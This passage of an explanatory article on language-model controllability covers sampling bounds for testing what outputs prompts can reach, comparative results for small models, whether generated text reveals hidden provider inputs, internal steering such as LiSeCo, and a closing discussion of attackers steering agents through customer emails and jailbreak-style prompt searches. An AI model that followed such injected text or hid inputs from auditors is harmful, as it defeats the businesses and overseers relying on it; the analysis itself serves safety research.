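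The number of conversations needed follows from a short calculation. Divide the scale into N bins, and ignore any bin that comes up with probability below p when the tester picks requests at random. The chance that m conversations all miss a given remaining bin is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance that they miss at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, the tester needs

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p),

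and at least N conversations in any case. With 10 bins and p and δ both 0.05, 104 are enough. The calculation assumes nothing about how the model works.

The tester repeats this from many starting contexts and keeps only the values reached from all of them. Cheng and colleagues used 61 contexts. A value that can be reached from fewer than 90 percent of contexts has less than a 0.2 percent chance of being reached from all 61.

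But the procedure also removes values that should stay. A value that 95 percent of contexts can reach meets the definition but has only about a 4 percent chance of passing all 61. This contradicts Cheng and colleagues' statement that their estimate never leaves out such values. Their results may therefore understate how controllable the models are.

The table gives the share of each range that three small models covered after five turns, when the first request included five examples.

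| Requested property | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or an odd number | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Success at one task did not predict success at another. For example, Gemma covered the whole range of formality but not the choice between even and odd. Larger models generally did better. In the Qwen3 family, control of formality, text length and word length improved as the models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, although accuracy levelled off in some tasks.

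How a model was prompted mattered as much as which model it was. Without examples, none of the three models covered the whole range of formality. Gemma covered barely half of it after five turns, but covered all of it once it had five examples. *Controllable AI* (2026) presents Gemma's result without examples and describes the rest of the range as provably unreachable, but that limit can only apply to prompting without examples.

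Coverage also doesn't measure how reliably a model follows requests. SmolLM usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but its coverage was zero, probably because a few contexts failed. When the researchers let the models pick tokens at random, all three covered both options. A model that ignored the request and chose between even and odd at random would also cover both, given enough tries. Among image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL covered the full range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. FLUX-s was much better at following requests for a given number of objects, with a typical correlation above 0.9, but it was still off by about 3.5 objects when asked for between 0 and 20.

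Feedback helped Qwen reach one formality target but not another. When the tester asked for a formality of 76 percent, Qwen's first sentence scored 64, and one correction brought it to 76. When the tester asked for 96 percent, Qwen scored 99.7 and stayed above 99.6 through four corrections. It mostly changed the ending of a sentence about proceeding to a "designated location", and these small changes did not lower the score by the few points required.

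Cheng and colleagues stress that each guarantee holds only for the chosen requests, scoring program and starting contexts. The number of conversations needed also grows quickly when a tester wants fine detail or tests several properties at once. They suggest using just two bins, such as safe and unsafe. This avoids the increase caused by fine detail, but the test can still miss rare failures.

### Whether the text reveals the state

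In *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (2025), the published version of the 2024 paper, Liu, Soatto and colleagues proved that standard language models are observable from their text. The numbers inside the model depend only on its weights and the text in its context window, so the model has no separate memory that could differ while the text stays the same. Every token the model writes goes into that window. If the window holds 1,000 tokens, then after 1,000 tokens of output it contains only text the user has seen. A user who also sees the whole original prompt knows the state from the beginning.

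This is useful to an auditor, because anyone with the weights and a complete log can recompute what happened inside the model at any step. But the result would be billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. Knowing the agent's present state also doesn't reveal what it would do in a different one.

The proof fails if the model reads anything that the user can't see, such as a provider's hidden instructions, or if it feeds internal numbers back to itself without first turning them into words. Liu and colleagues tested this in two old models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, by placing one of 100 hidden tokens before the user's prompt and comparing the resulting texts. Even after 100 tokens of output, about 35 percent of the hidden tokens gave identical text in GPT-2, and about 20 percent did in LLaMA. When the models had a hidden memory that they updated from their own internal numbers, the largest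 group of indistinguishable histories made up about 80 percent of the histories in GPT-2 and about 30 percent in LLaMA.

A real set of hidden instructions is much longer than one token and probably leaves more traces. Users can also choose their questions, and Liu and colleagues reduced the largest group in GPT-2 to about 1 percent of the possibilities by optimizing the prompt. But they also built hidden inputs that left the text unchanged at first and altered it later, so a period of normal output doesn't show that nothing is hidden. The provider can choose the hidden input and so steer something the user can't see. A shop that rents its refund agent from another company is in the user's position.

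An auditor who can read the model's internal numbers may be able to recover the hidden text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) claims that, in general, different inputs produce different internal numbers, so the input can be recovered from them. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that several components of these models can turn different inputs into the same result, so the claim holds only if the possible inputs are restricted. Neither point helps a user who sees only the text.

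### From one reply to a long-running agent

These experiments tested control over one token or one feature of a reply, while a shop needs its refund agent to stay within a budget over thousands of actions. The formality test also ended as soon as a reply was close enough to the target, but a model may reach a target without staying there.

An agent's context also fills up with emails, search results and its own earlier decisions. The bound for self-attention suggests that instructions lose influence as this happens, because the weight g of the other text grows while the instructions still have only k tokens. A theorem about one layer can't establish this for a whole model, but a shop could test it by giving the same instruction at the start of short and long tasks.

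Nosrati and colleagues classify prompting as feedforward control, which has no guarantee of stability. They also describe methods that use feedback inside the model. One of these, LiSeCo, trains a simple rule that scores the model's internal numbers for a property such as toxicity. Whenever the score leaves the allowed range, LiSeCo makes the smallest change to those numbers that brings it back. For example, if the score is 3x + 4y, its current value is 10 and the limit is 5, the smallest change lowers x by 0.6 and y by 0.8. The guarantee covers only the score, so the text can still be toxic if the rule scores it wrongly. Nosrati and colleagues conclude that safety over long tasks remains unresolved, and that hard limits with verifiable guarantees are still largely missing.

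### Who does the steering

Controllability doesn't depend on who chooses the input. If a short prompt can make a model produce almost any token, an attacker can use one as well as a supervisor can. One of the search methods that Bhargava and colleagues used comes from research on prompts that make models ignore their safety training. Soatto and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their theory, and proposed that designers guide the choice of tokens away from bad states before the model reaches them, as a robot steers around an obstacle.

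A shop therefore wants its own instructions to be able to change the refund agent's behavior a lot, and a customer's email to hardly change it at all. These goals conflict because both texts arrive as tokens in the same context. Training can teach a model to give them different weight, and a tester can measure the difference by estimating one controllable set for each source of text.

The second requirement is much harder to confirm. A search may find a prompt that an attacker could use to produce a bad output, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The sampling guarantee covers only requests drawn from the tester's own distribution, and attackers choose theirs differently. The theorem on self-attention covers every prompt up to a given length, which is the kind of guarantee needed here, but nobody has extended it to a whole model. Until somebody does, the payment gateway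 has to enforce any firm limit on payments.
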